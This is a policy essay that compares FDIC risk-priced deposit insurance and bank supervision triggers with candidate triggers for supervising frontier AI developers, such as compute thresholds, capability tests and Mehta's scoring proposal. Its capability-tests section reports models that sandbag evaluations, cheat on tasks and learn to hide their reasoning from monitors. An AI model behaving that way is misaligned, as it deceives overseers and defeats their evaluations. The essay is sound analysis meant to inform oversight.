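An outsider can verify a figure by recalculating it from the firm's records or by comparing it with someone else's estimate of the same thing. The German study exposed the banks' optimism because several banks had assessed the same borrowers. An AI developer might design its own test and be the only one to run it, which would leave a supervisor with no other estimate to compare.

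A trigger must require a step that the firm can still take. An order to raise capital helps while investors are willing to buy the firm's shares, but in 2008 they often were not. Because an early trigger will mostly apply to sound firms, the first step it requires should be one that a sound firm can take without serious harm.

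## Do risk-priced insurance fees make banks take less risk?

Risk-priced fees probably make banks somewhat safer. In the mid-1990s, US banks whose premiums rose more steeply with risk were more likely to move into the cheapest premium category and stay there. But banks found ways to avoid the charge, and the FDIC has rarely charged the riskiest banks anything close to what their insurance is worth.

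### Why a flat premium rewards risk

Deposit insurance works like a put option, the right to sell something at a fixed price. If a bank's assets are worth less than its deposits, the owners can walk away and leave the FDIC to cover the difference, much as if they had sold it the assets for the full amount of the deposits. Merton (1977), in *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees*, used this equivalence to price the guarantee with the Black-Scholes formula for valuing options. If all the deposits fall due on one date, the guarantee is worth

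G = D × N(−d₂) − V × N(−d₁)

where d₁ = [ln(V/D) + σ²T/2] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T.

V is the market value of the bank's assets today. D is what the bank will owe its depositors, discounted to today at the risk-free interest rate. T is the number of years until the deposits fall due, and ln is the natural logarithm. σ is the volatility of the assets, measured as the standard deviation of their annual return. N(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below x.

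Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and discounted deposits of 95, and the period is one year. At 5 percent volatility, d₁ is 1.051 and d₂ is 1.001, so G = 95 × 0.15845 − 100 × 0.14666, or about 0.4. At 15 percent volatility, d₁ is 0.417 and d₂ is 0.267, so G = 95 × 0.39475 − 100 × 0.33836, or about 3.7.

The assets are worth 100 in both cases, but the owners' stake is worth V − D + G, less the premium. With a flat premium of 0.4, that is about 5.0 at the safer bank and 8.3 at the riskier one. Managers who triple the bank's volatility therefore make its owners 3.3 richer at the FDIC's expense, without finding a single better loan. More capital makes the guarantee less valuable, but the owners still gain from risk:

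| Asset volatility | Value of guarantee, deposits of 95 | Value of guarantee, deposits of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 15% | 3.7 | 2.0 |

Most real banks are much safer than the ones in this example. On Merton's assumptions, the bank with deposits of 95 has a 16 percent chance of being insolvent at year-end, even at the lowest volatility. The formula also assumes the insurer does nothing until the deposits fall due, so the guarantee costs less than the formula implies if a supervisor closes weak banks sooner.

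### What the FDIC has charged

At first, the FDIC charged every bank the same premium of 8.3 cents per $100 of deposits, or 8.3 basis points (hundredths of a percent). A 1991 Treasury report, reproduced by Tax Notes, warned that banks that exploited this flat rate would outgrow those that did not.

The risk-based system that began in 1993 sorted banks into nine groups by capital and examiners' ratings. The table shows what each group paid per $100 of deposits and, in brackets, the share of such banks that failed within five years. The FDIC later calculated the failure rates from data for 1985 to 2000. For the years before the system existed, it worked out which group each bank would have been in.

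| Capital | Rated 1 or 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 23 cents (0.8%) | 26 cents (2.7%) | 29 cents (6.8%) |
| Adequately capitalized | 26 cents (2.0%) | 29 cents (5.5%) | 30 cents (14.4%) |
| Less than adequately capitalized | 29 cents (2.3%) | 30 cents (7.1%) | 31 cents (28.8%) |

The categories ranked banks well by risk, but the premiums hardly reflected the ranking. Banks in the worst group failed about 37 times as often as those in the best group but paid only about a third more. Garnett and colleagues explain that the FDIC had to rebuild its fund and could only raise most of the money from the best group, because most banks were in it. The FDIC also feared that a much higher premium would cause banks that were already weak to fail.

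Once the fund was full, the best group paid nothing from 1996 to 2006. That group included more than 9,500 institutions at the end of 1999, although the FDIC noted in a report that their risks differed. By 2005, more than 1,100 new banks held $262 billion of deposits and had never paid a premium.

Congress ended the decade of free insurance with the Federal Deposit Insurance Reform Act of 2005, which became law in February 2006 and let the FDIC charge every bank regardless of how full the fund was. Banks that had built up the fund in the early 1990s received a credit of about $4.7 billion. The FDIC reduced the nine groups to four and, from 2007, charged from 5 basis points for the safest banks to 43 for the riskiest. Most banks were still in the safest group, where a formula based on ratings and financial ratios set rates between 5 and 7 basis points. The FDIC left banks' reserves for bad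 loans out of that formula, because a bank could otherwise have cut its premium by setting aside less for losses.

The formula identified the weaker banks, but their premiums were barely higher. Between 2007 and 2012, within the safest group of banks, the riskiest quarter were nine times as likely to fail within five years as the safest quarter (4.6 percent against 0.5 percent). Before adjustments for how the banks were funded, their premiums differed by at most 2 basis points in 2007 and 2008, and at most 4 from 2009.

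After the financial crisis, the FDIC changed how it measures and charges for risk. Since 2011 it has given each large bank two scores. One reflects supervisors' ratings and the bank's ability to withstand stress, using measures such as risky assets, concentrated lending and ready cash. The other estimates how much the deposit insurance fund would lose if the bank failed. Together they determine the bank's rate, which the FDIC can adjust within limits. In 2016 it moved small banks to a formula based on their chance of failing within three years. Both systems are meant to charge banks for risks when they take them, before losses occur.

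In the FDIC's tests, the new methods did much better than the old ones. On an accuracy scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the new small-bank formula scored 0.70 in identifying at the end of 2006 which banks would fail by 2009, while its predecessor scored 0.35. But the FDIC had fitted the new formula to data that included those failures, so the next crisis will be a harder test.

The FDIC now applies the rate to a bank's average total assets minus its tangible equity, which is roughly everything the bank owes. It used to apply the rate to domestic deposits, so a bank could lower its premium by borrowing in other ways. Banks with more than $10 billion of assets held 80 percent of the industry's assets, and their share of the premiums rose from 70 percent to about 80 percent after the change.

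### Two banks and their bills

FDIC's *Assessments, Revised Deposit Insurance Assessment Rates* (2022) raised all initial rates by 2 basis points from the start of 2023. They now run from 5 to 32 basis points a year (FDIC 2024). After adjustments for how banks fund themselves, rates range from 2.5 to 32 basis points for established small banks and from 2.5 to 42 for large ones.

Two established small banks, each with average assets of $1 billion and tangible equity of $80 million, would both pay fees on the difference, $920 million. One with safe loans and a good rating could pay 5 basis points, or $460,000 a year, while one in serious trouble could pay 32 basis points, or about $2.9 million. A bank of this size that earned 1 percent on its assets would make $10 million a year, so the gap of about $2.5 million is a quarter of its annual profit, which is enough for a healthy bank's managers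 to notice.

The difference between a bank's bills at the lowest and highest rates is small compared with the value of the guarantee. For a bank with assets of 100, the difference is 0.25. In Merton's formula, with discounted deposits of 90, raising volatility from 5 to 10 percent makes the guarantee worth nearly 0.7 more. The owners would keep more than half of that gain even if the bank went straight from the lowest rate to the highest.

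A small bank's premium also would not rise straight to that level, because its rate depends partly on its examiners' ratings. The 2016 schedule, as raised by 2 basis points, caps the initial rate at 18 basis points for any small bank rated 1 or 2. If examiners are slow to downgrade a bank, as they often have been, its premium will be slow to rise too.

### How far premiums fall short

Investors who lend to a bank without insurance charge extra interest for the risk that it defaults. In *Market Pricing of Deposit Insurance*, Duffie, Jarrow and colleagues (2008) use the prices of a bank's debt to estimate what insurance on its deposits should cost. They multiply the extra interest on short-term debt by the insurer's expected percentage loss if the bank fails, divided by the investors'. If investors charge an extra 100 basis points and expect to lose 50% in a default, and the insurer expects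 to lose 20%, the fair premium is 100 × 0.2/0.5, or 40 basis points.

Flanagan, Kim and colleagues (2025) use this method in *How Do Government Guarantees Affect Deposit Supply?* and estimate that the fair premium in 2002 was as high as 64 basis points, when most banks paid between 0 and 3. They estimate the resulting subsidy at 40 to 90 basis points, depending on the bank's risk and assumed losses. At a bank with insured deposits equal to 60 percent of its assets, a subsidy of 90 basis points is worth 0.54 percent of assets a year, which could add more than 5 percentage points to the return on equity. These estimates come from the years when most banks paid nothing. Premiums now vary more, and the gap may well be smaller today.

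Part of the gap depends on what "fair" means. According to VoxEU, the extra interest that investors demand covers the average loss from default and compensates them for risk they cannot spread. Say two banks each have a 1 percent chance of failing this year at a cost of 20. The average loss is 0.2 for both. But if one would fail because of a local fraud and the other only in a national slump, a private insurer would charge the second bank more, because many other banks would fail at the same time. An insurer that charges both banks 0.2 gives them a reason to prefer risks that make banks fail together.

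### What banks did when the price changed

Cornett, Mehran and Tehranian (1998), in *The impact of risk-based premiums on FDIC-insured institutions*, studied how bank shares reacted to announcements in 1991 and 1992. News that made risk-based pricing more likely raised the value of healthy, well-capitalized banks and lowered that of risky ones. Investors evidently thought the flat premium was moving money from safe banks to risky ones, but share prices don't show whether any bank later changed its lending.

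The best evidence comes from Shoukry (2024), *Insurance Pricing, Distortions, and Moral Hazard*, which studies the six quarters from July 1995 to the end of 1996, when the FDIC ran one insurance fund mainly for banks and another mainly for thrifts. The bank fund reached its target first, so the FDIC cut its members' premiums. The rate for its safest members fell from 23 basis points to 4 and then to zero, while equally safe members of the thrift fund still paid 23. The riskiest members paid 27 basis points more than the safest in the bank fund, but only 8 more in the thrift fund. Institutions with the same capital and ratings could therefore save very different amounts by becoming safer, depending on which fund insured them.

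Members of the bank fund responded as the theory predicts. Compared with similar members of the thrift fund, risky ones became more likely to move to a cheaper category, and safe ones became less likely to move to a more expensive one. These differences appeared during the six quarters and just before them, when institutions could see the change coming. There was little sign of them in other periods.

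This evidence is fairly strong, but it has one important weakness. Shoukry counts an institution as safer if it moved to a better premium category, and categories depend on reported capital and examiners' ratings. A bank that delayed recognizing a loss could look safer without being safer, although its examiners would have had to miss this. The economy was also growing, and very few institutions started in the risky categories.

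Shoukry suggests that fairly small differences in premiums may be enough to discourage risk-taking. Paying the higher rates cut thrifts' annual return on assets by about 0.165 percentage points, a fifth of what they had been earning. Among institutions that paid the same premium, those that took more risk did not earn more on average, so for an ordinary bank, extra risk would not have been worth a higher premium. But average returns are a poor guide to what a nearly insolvent bank will do, because its owners will take a bet that loses money on average when someone else covers the loss.

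Members of the thrift fund also tried to avoid the higher charge. They cut deposits as a share of their liabilities by about 1.2 percentage points and replaced them with loans from the government-sponsored Federal Home Loan Banks, on which the FDIC charged no fee. To make up lost income, they held less cash and fewer securities and expanded their lending faster, which left them with less money on hand to cover withdrawals.

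A quirk in the rules let institutions with deposits in both funds move deposits to the cheaper one. In 1995 Home Savings of America sold more than $8 billion of deposits to Greenpoint Financial. Home Savings's deposits in the thrift fund fell by about $7 billion that year, but Greenpoint's rose by only about $3 billion. Removing $7 billion from the thrift fund's base saved roughly $16 million a year at the lowest rate.

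The wider fee base introduced in 2011 closed the first of these escape routes. Garnett and colleagues cite a Bank for International Settlements study which found that US banks, especially large ones, then moved back towards deposit funding. The study found no such shift at US branches of foreign banks, which the change did not affect.

Higher premiums can also encourage risk. Karels and Weber, in *Do Deposit Insurance Premiums Affect Bank Risk-Taking?*, found that higher premiums between 1972 and 1995 increased bank risk overall, measured by how much returns on assets varied. This is consistent with the behaviour of the thrifts, which made more loans when their premiums were relatively high. For nearly all of the period Karels and Weber studied, every bank paid the same rate. Raising every bank's premium reduces income without rewarding safety, so any incentive to be careful has to come from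 the difference between the rates for safe and risky banks.

Flanagan and colleagues studied what banks do when their risk rises faster than their premium. In quarterly data from 1986 to 2023, banks whose loan-loss provisions were one standard deviation higher relative to their loans had 0.5 percent more insured deposits. They also paid slightly more interest on those deposits (2.2 to 2.7 basis points), which suggests that they were seeking the money rather than only receiving it from nervous savers. Banks that failed increased their total deposits by 35 percent as failure approached, mostly with insured money.

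Flanagan and colleagues conclude that banks collect more insured deposits because the subsidy on them has grown. Another possible explanation is that weak banks need to replace the uninsured depositors who are leaving, and would do so even at a fair premium. The finding that failing banks grow is hard to reconcile with Gilbert's study of the 1980s, in which most failed banks shrank in their last year. However, the two studies cover different periods, and Flanagan and colleagues follow each bank for four years before it fails. Under either explanation, a premium that lags behind risk does little to discourage a troubled bank from taking more insured deposits.

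### What the insurer cannot see

A bank usually knows more about its loans than its insurer does. In *Is Fairly Priced Deposit Insurance Possible?* (1992), the economists Yuk-Shee Chan, Stuart Greenbaum and Anjan Thakor showed that this can make fair pricing impossible in a competitive banking market.

Merton's example shows why. If the insurer charges the risky bank 3.7 for a guarantee worth 3.7, the bank gains nothing from the insurance. If it passes itself off as the safe bank, it pays 0.4 and gains 3.3. The risky bank therefore does better by hiding its risk unless the insurer gives it a discount of similar size for being honest, and then the premium is no longer fair.

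The insurer might instead offer the low premium only to banks that hold more capital, in the hope that risky banks will refuse. With discounted deposits of 90, the fair premium for the safe bank drops to 0.03, but the guarantee is still worth 2.0 to the risky bank. The risky bank therefore still profits from pretending to be safe, though less than before. It will refuse the offer only if replacing deposits with capital costs it more than it would gain. In the 1992 model, that happens only if deposits carry some special advantage, such as a subsidy or protection from competition.

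Examinations are the practical way to reduce the information that only the bank has. When the FDIC designed its first risk-based system, it decided that supervisors' judgments were a sounder basis for pricing than published accounts. It also used capital ratios so that a weak bank could lower its premium as soon as its figures improved. Shoukry notes that fewer than half the members of the International Association of Deposit Insurers used any risk-based pricing at the end of 2018.

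### Why the bill comes at a bad time

Even an insurer that knows a bank's risk exactly may not want to charge for it once the bank is weak. Of the banks in the riskiest category between 2007 and 2012, 60.6 percent failed within five years, or roughly 17 percent a year if the failures are spread evenly. If each failure cost the fund 24 percent of the bank's assets, the average Balla and colleagues found for the financial crisis, a fair premium would be about 4 percent of assets a year. Many of these banks had less capital than that, so the premium alone could have made them insolvent. The FDIC's top base rates for them were 43 basis points in 2007 and 45 from 2009. The FDIC knowingly undercharges the weakest banks, and safer banks make up the difference.

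Premiums also rise for healthy banks in a recession, because the law requires the FDIC to rebuild the fund when failures have drained it. According to the FDIC, the cost of closing banks and protecting depositors after 2008 far exceeded the fund's income. The FDIC raised base rates for the safest category from 5–7 basis points to 12–16. A bank's bill could double even though its risk hadn't changed, while its borrowers were struggling and its profits falling, which left it with less money to lend.

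In good times, the pressure is to lower fees. By June 2025 the fund equaled 1.36 percent of insured deposits, just above the legal minimum of 1.35 percent but well short of the FDIC's target of 2 percent, according to Reg Report's *2% designated reserve ratio continued for FDIC insurance fund* (2025). A year later the FDIC proposed to cut initial rates by 2 basis points for small banks and 1 for large ones. It would also raise the threshold for large banks from $10 billion of assets to $30 billion, which would move 76 banks out of the large-bank scorecard, S&P Global reports. Comments were due by August 31, 2026, according to Orrick (2026). An equal cut for all small banks leaves the gap between the rates of safe and risky ones unchanged, so it should not weaken their incentive to be careful. But the FDIC would collect less while few banks are failing, and would probably have to collect more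 when many are.

The FDIC charged other banks a different kind of fee, called a special assessment, to recover the cost of rescuing uninsured depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank in 2023. The rate was 3.36 basis points a quarter on each bank's uninsured deposits above $5 billion, as of the end of 2022. The FDIC's *Special Assessment Collection* cuts the eighth quarterly charge to 2.97 basis points to avoid collecting too much. A bank with $25 billion of uninsured deposits would pay on $20 billion, or about $53 million over the two years. If the FDIC still collects more than the loss, it will return the excess by reducing banks' ordinary premiums, according to an FDIC memo.

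Collecting the money afterwards let the FDIC wait until the panic was over and spread the cost. It also meant that the surviving banks paid for a loss caused by the risks of the two failed banks, which paid nothing. Because the charge was based on deposits at a past date, no bank could reduce it by becoming safer. At most, banks with large uninsured deposits now know that they may have to pay for the next rescue, which is a much weaker deterrent than a premium that rises as they take the risk.

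## What could a trigger for an AI developer measure?

No single figure works as a trigger for AI developers the way the capital ratio does for banks. Training compute gives the earliest warning, but it has become a poor guide to what a model can do. Capability tests come closer to measuring the danger, but their results depend on how hard the tester tries and go out of date within months. The hardest figures to falsify would be those an outsider can check against another source, such as a log of the developer's chip use.

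| Indicator | Who can measure it now | When it warns | Easiest way to manipulate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer | Before training starts | Leave some computing out of the count |
| Capability tests | The developer, sometimes outside evaluators | During or after training | Test without much effort |
| Strength of safeguards | The developer, contractors, government institutes | Before release | Train the model to resist only the known attacks |
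| Security of model weights | The developer and its auditors | Before a theft, if someone looks | Limit what the auditor examines |
| Incidents | The developer | After something has gone wrong | Monitor less |
| Share of AI research done by AI | The developer, with some outside review | Before faster progress shows up in products | Choose a convenient definition |

### Training compute

A trigger could measure training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers have to plan for compute, so they could tell a supervisor about a large training run before it begins. Lawmakers settled on 10^26 operations as a rough threshold for the next generation of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research had found models above that threshold to be especially dangerous.

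The threshold looks badly placed in light of figures that Anthropic's chief science officer published in December 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released that year had needed fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan attributes the low operation counts to better algorithms, which now get more out of each operation.

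Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs can miss capable models, and that relying on it alone had left the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, but he cannot be sure because they keep their training compute secret.

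The figure includes the later stages of training, but "most" leaves room for exceptions, and Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded 10^26, as commenters noted in a forum thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A law that covers any company with one model above that threshold might therefore still cover Anthropic, while a trigger applied to each model separately would miss most of its released models.

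Lowering the threshold fixes this only for a while. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. After two years a developer would need a ninth as much, so a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to about 10^25 to catch the same ability. Each cut also brings in more companies, including some whose models are far from the frontier.

Compute is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the compute used to generate artificial training data, or training runs that fail and restart. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations on its final run and 2 × 10^25 to generate data for it, the model crosses the threshold only if both count. Developers would have a reason to stay just under the threshold, and regulators would then have to audit training methods in detail, with little gain in safety.

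The annual spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer would avoid most of these problems. Spending of $1 billion a year is a sensible threshold for deciding whom to supervise, but it doesn't help the supervisor decide when to act, because a developer's research budget does not rise when its safeguards fail.

### Pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a different measure, the loss from pretraining, which is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. These limits would be triggers in the sense used for banks, except that the developers would enforce them on themselves. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz,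 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging a drawback of publishing the numbers, which is that it shows competitors where OpenAI stands.

Pretraining loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on the same unseen sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. A supervisor who watched only compute could have missed much of this change.

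But loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which carries its own alignment risks. The companies also measure loss on different text, so their figures are not comparable.

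A developer could also evade the limit on purpose. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text poorly, so it might stay within the limit. They still think a limit on loss would be better than nothing, as one part of a wider set of rules.

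### Capability tests

A capability test directly measures whether a model can do something dangerous. For biological weapons, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and developers compare their success rates. In December 2025, METR counted capability thresholds in nine of twelve company frameworks. Most of these thresholds are verbal descriptions. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds in its framework as more flexible, while xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks in theirs.

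Low scores are hard to interpret because a tester can only measure what it manages to get out of the model. The same model does better on many tasks when it has longer to think, and better still with the right software tools. A developer that tests with a small computing budget can therefore report a low score without falsifying anything. Only seven of the twelve frameworks say that the company will try to draw out a model's full abilities. If a high score brought compulsory restrictions, developers would be more tempted to test lazily. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that triggers based on dangerous properties would discourage developers from looking for those properties at all.

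The model itself may also deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Mehta cites two 2024 studies, by van der Weij and colleagues and by Meinke and colleagues, as evidence that frontier models can recognise a test and do this. Banks understated the risk of their loans when the estimates determined how much capital they needed, but the loans themselves could not change their behaviour during an examination.

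Evaluators can check for sandbagging, which is when a model underperforms on purpose. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used another AI to read the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says this helped establish that GPT-5 was probably not sandbagging, and also caught many cases of the model cheating, which can make a score too high. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results might mislead.

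This check works only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. A model that is penalized in training for what it writes there may learn to write something more acceptable without changing its behavior. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists exposing models' reasoning to this kind of pressure among the company's own lapses. A supervisor who relied on written reasoning would have to inspect how the developer trained the model as well as how the model performed.

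Tests can also become too easy. METR's best-known measure is the 50 percent time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate. By March 2026 the best models could do nearly every task in METR's set. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A supervisor could not have told whether the model had crossed a 20-hour threshold.

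METR has since added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgment. To prevent the problem, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to define at least one risk tier that their model has not reached. This guarantees that a higher tier is defined, but someone still has to build a test hard enough to show when a model reaches it.

### How quickly a reading goes out of date

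*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. This is a problem for any supervisor who reviews developers on a fixed schedule. Suppose the supervisor wants to act before any model reaches a horizon of 100 hours. The table shows how much the horizon would grow between reviews if the trend continued, and the lowest reading that would have to count as a warning.

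| Time between reviews | Growth in time horizon | Reading that should already trigger action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 82 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 56 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 32 hours |
| 12 months | 10 times | 10 hours |
| 20 months | 47 times | 2 hours |

The last row is the average gap between US bank examinations in 1986. Congress judged that gap too long and required annual examinations, which would still be much too slow for AI. Even quarterly reviews leave little margin if the developer then needs three months to build better safeguards, because the supervisor would have to act on the six-month figure of 32 hours.

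The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. At the current pace, that is more than four months of progress in either direction. A rule could use the trend to set how often reviews happen, but the data are too imprecise to support imposing restrictions at exactly 100 hours.

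Equal proportional increases in time horizon do not mean equal progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Fast growth at short time horizons therefore exaggerated how quickly models were improving.

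Benchmark tasks may also differ from real work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons at an 80 percent success rate and found that those inferred from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI reported for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google reported for its own. A trigger based on benchmarks might therefore come well before a model could do the same work in practice. An early trigger is useful if the required step places little burden on the developer, but much harder to justify if it stops a company from releasing a product.

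Timing also depends on which models the supervisor can see. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's December chart included three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model scored well above the company's best public one. Even frequent reviews would have missed all three if they covered only released models.

### Safeguards, security and incidents

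Safeguards are the closest thing an AI developer has to a bank's capital, since they are meant to keep a dangerous ability from causing harm. All twelve frameworks in METR's count promise safeguards on released models. Testers measure the strength of safeguards by trying to get past them, but the results can make safeguards look stronger than they are. If 1,000 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, someone who made another 1,000 attempts would have a 95 percent chance of getting through at least once. A developer can also train its model to resist the attacks in a known test while leaving it open to others. New attacks appear after release, so a good test result may be out of date within months.

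Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model and remove its safeguards. Eleven of the twelve frameworks cover weight security, and a supervisor could check who has access, how much of that access the company monitors, and when someone last audited it. These checks, like GAO's proposed check on banks' lending policies, do not require an estimate of risk. They have to come before a theft, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. They also have to cover more than the weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer that fails to vet new staff, or lets a foreign adversary steal an algorithm it could use to build a powerful model from scratch.

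Incidents are a lagging indicator, but small ones may come before large ones. Anthropic also disclosed in its August report that unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. A supervisor would want to know about that even if no harm followed.

An incident count depends on how hard the developer looks for incidents. Suppose one developer monitors 90 percent of what its agents do and finds 18 incidents, while another monitors 20 percent and finds 5. If incidents are equally common in the unmonitored part, the true totals are 20 and 25, so the developer with fewer reports has the worse record. A trigger based on the number of reports would punish the more careful developer. A better trigger would measure the share of activity that a developer monitors, or its failure to report something that an outsider later discovers.

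### How much of the research AI does

If AI takes over more of the work of improving AI, capabilities could grow faster than any review schedule allows for. The share of research done by AI could therefore be one of the earliest warnings. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish that share, along with measures of how well it oversees its agents and how it allocates its computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February.

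The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and "led" is ambiguous. An AI that writes all the code for an experiment a person designed might count as leading it or as helping. A developer that wanted a lower figure could have an employee approve each step. The share also does not directly measure speed, because people could still limit the pace even if an AI did most of the work.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an outside attempt to measure how much AI is speeding up research, made with unusually good access to the company. It suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there, Newsroom America reports, but both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to interpret the evidence. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors.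 METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report also relied substantially on non-public evidence. Bank examiners routinely see confidential loan files, and an AI supervisor with the same powers would not depend on what a developer was willing to publish.

A developer's use of its chips is easier to check. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job its chips run, sort the jobs by purpose, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, after an outside audit. Their example of a disclosure looks like this:

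| Use of computing | Share |
|---|---|
| Research that makes models more capable | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Idle | 7% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Serving customers, with the results used for training | 2% |

The shares must add up to everything the company's chips could have done, so an auditor who knows how many chips there are can look for missing hours. This is the nearest thing in AI to a balance sheet. But a company could rent chips elsewhere and leave them out, or describe capability research as safety research. Dean and Larsen think their basic method would not withstand serious pressure to cheat, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. The figures would measure the effort a developer puts into more capable models, but not how dangerous those models are.

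### Mehta's three measures

Mehta's July 2026 proposal combines several of these indicators, as bank rules combine capital ratios. It applies to models that developers use internally and gives each one three scores.

Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a misaligned model *m* could do:

ECAR(m) = C(m) × A(m) × R(m)

C is the model's effective training compute. A is its autonomy, from 0 for a model that cannot act on its own to 1 for the most autonomous system in the industry. R is its reach, the share of users and other systems it could affect, measured against the most widely deployed model. A completely isolated model would otherwise score almost zero, so Mehta sets a small minimum for R once a model is capable enough.

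Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) measures how thoroughly people have tried to make the model misbehave:

CRTH(m) = Σ hᵢ × ιᵢ × αᵢ

For each group of testers *i*, h is the hours they spent, ι is their independence from the developer, and α is their level of access to the model. α is 1 for full access to the model's internals and 0.2 for access only through the public interface.

The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently a model behaves safely when testers attack it or give it long, unfamiliar tasks. It combines how reliably the model refuses harmful requests, follows policy and uses its tools with restraint. Mehta gives no formula for the score.

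The worked example is a hypothetical "Model X", an agent trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and used by about 400 researchers inside a large developer. Mehta puts its autonomy at 0.70, with a range of 0.55 to 0.85 because the developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can access. Its reach is 0.15, with a range of 0.10 to 0.25. The central estimates give an ECAR of 3.15 × 10^25, below the strictest tier's threshold of 5 × 10^25. But Mehta uses the top of each range, which gives about 6.4 × 10^25 and puts Model X in that tier. If fuller disclosure had brought the upper limits down to 0.75 and 0.20, the result would have been 4.5 × 10^25, and Model X would have stayed out of that tier.

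Model X has had 1,680 hours of testing, but most of them count for little:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours and an ARS of 0.75. Model X scores 0.62 because its safe behaviour weakens on long tasks. The developer would have to restrict the agent's network access and stop it from writing to the company's software pipeline until an independent audit. The developer would also have to arrange an independent evaluation, and could not give the agent more users or tools. All the thresholds are illustrative, and Mehta has not tested the system on a real model.

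The proposal penalizes secrecy and shallow testing, which few of the single indicators do. Its weakest part is probably C, which Mehta calls "effective" compute without explaining how to adjust it for better algorithms. If a rival's model matched Model X with a tenth of the compute, and nobody made that adjustment, its ECAR would be about an eighth of the threshold for the strictest tier. A model trained with 10^26 operations and a reach of 0.25 could never meet that threshold, however autonomous it was. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

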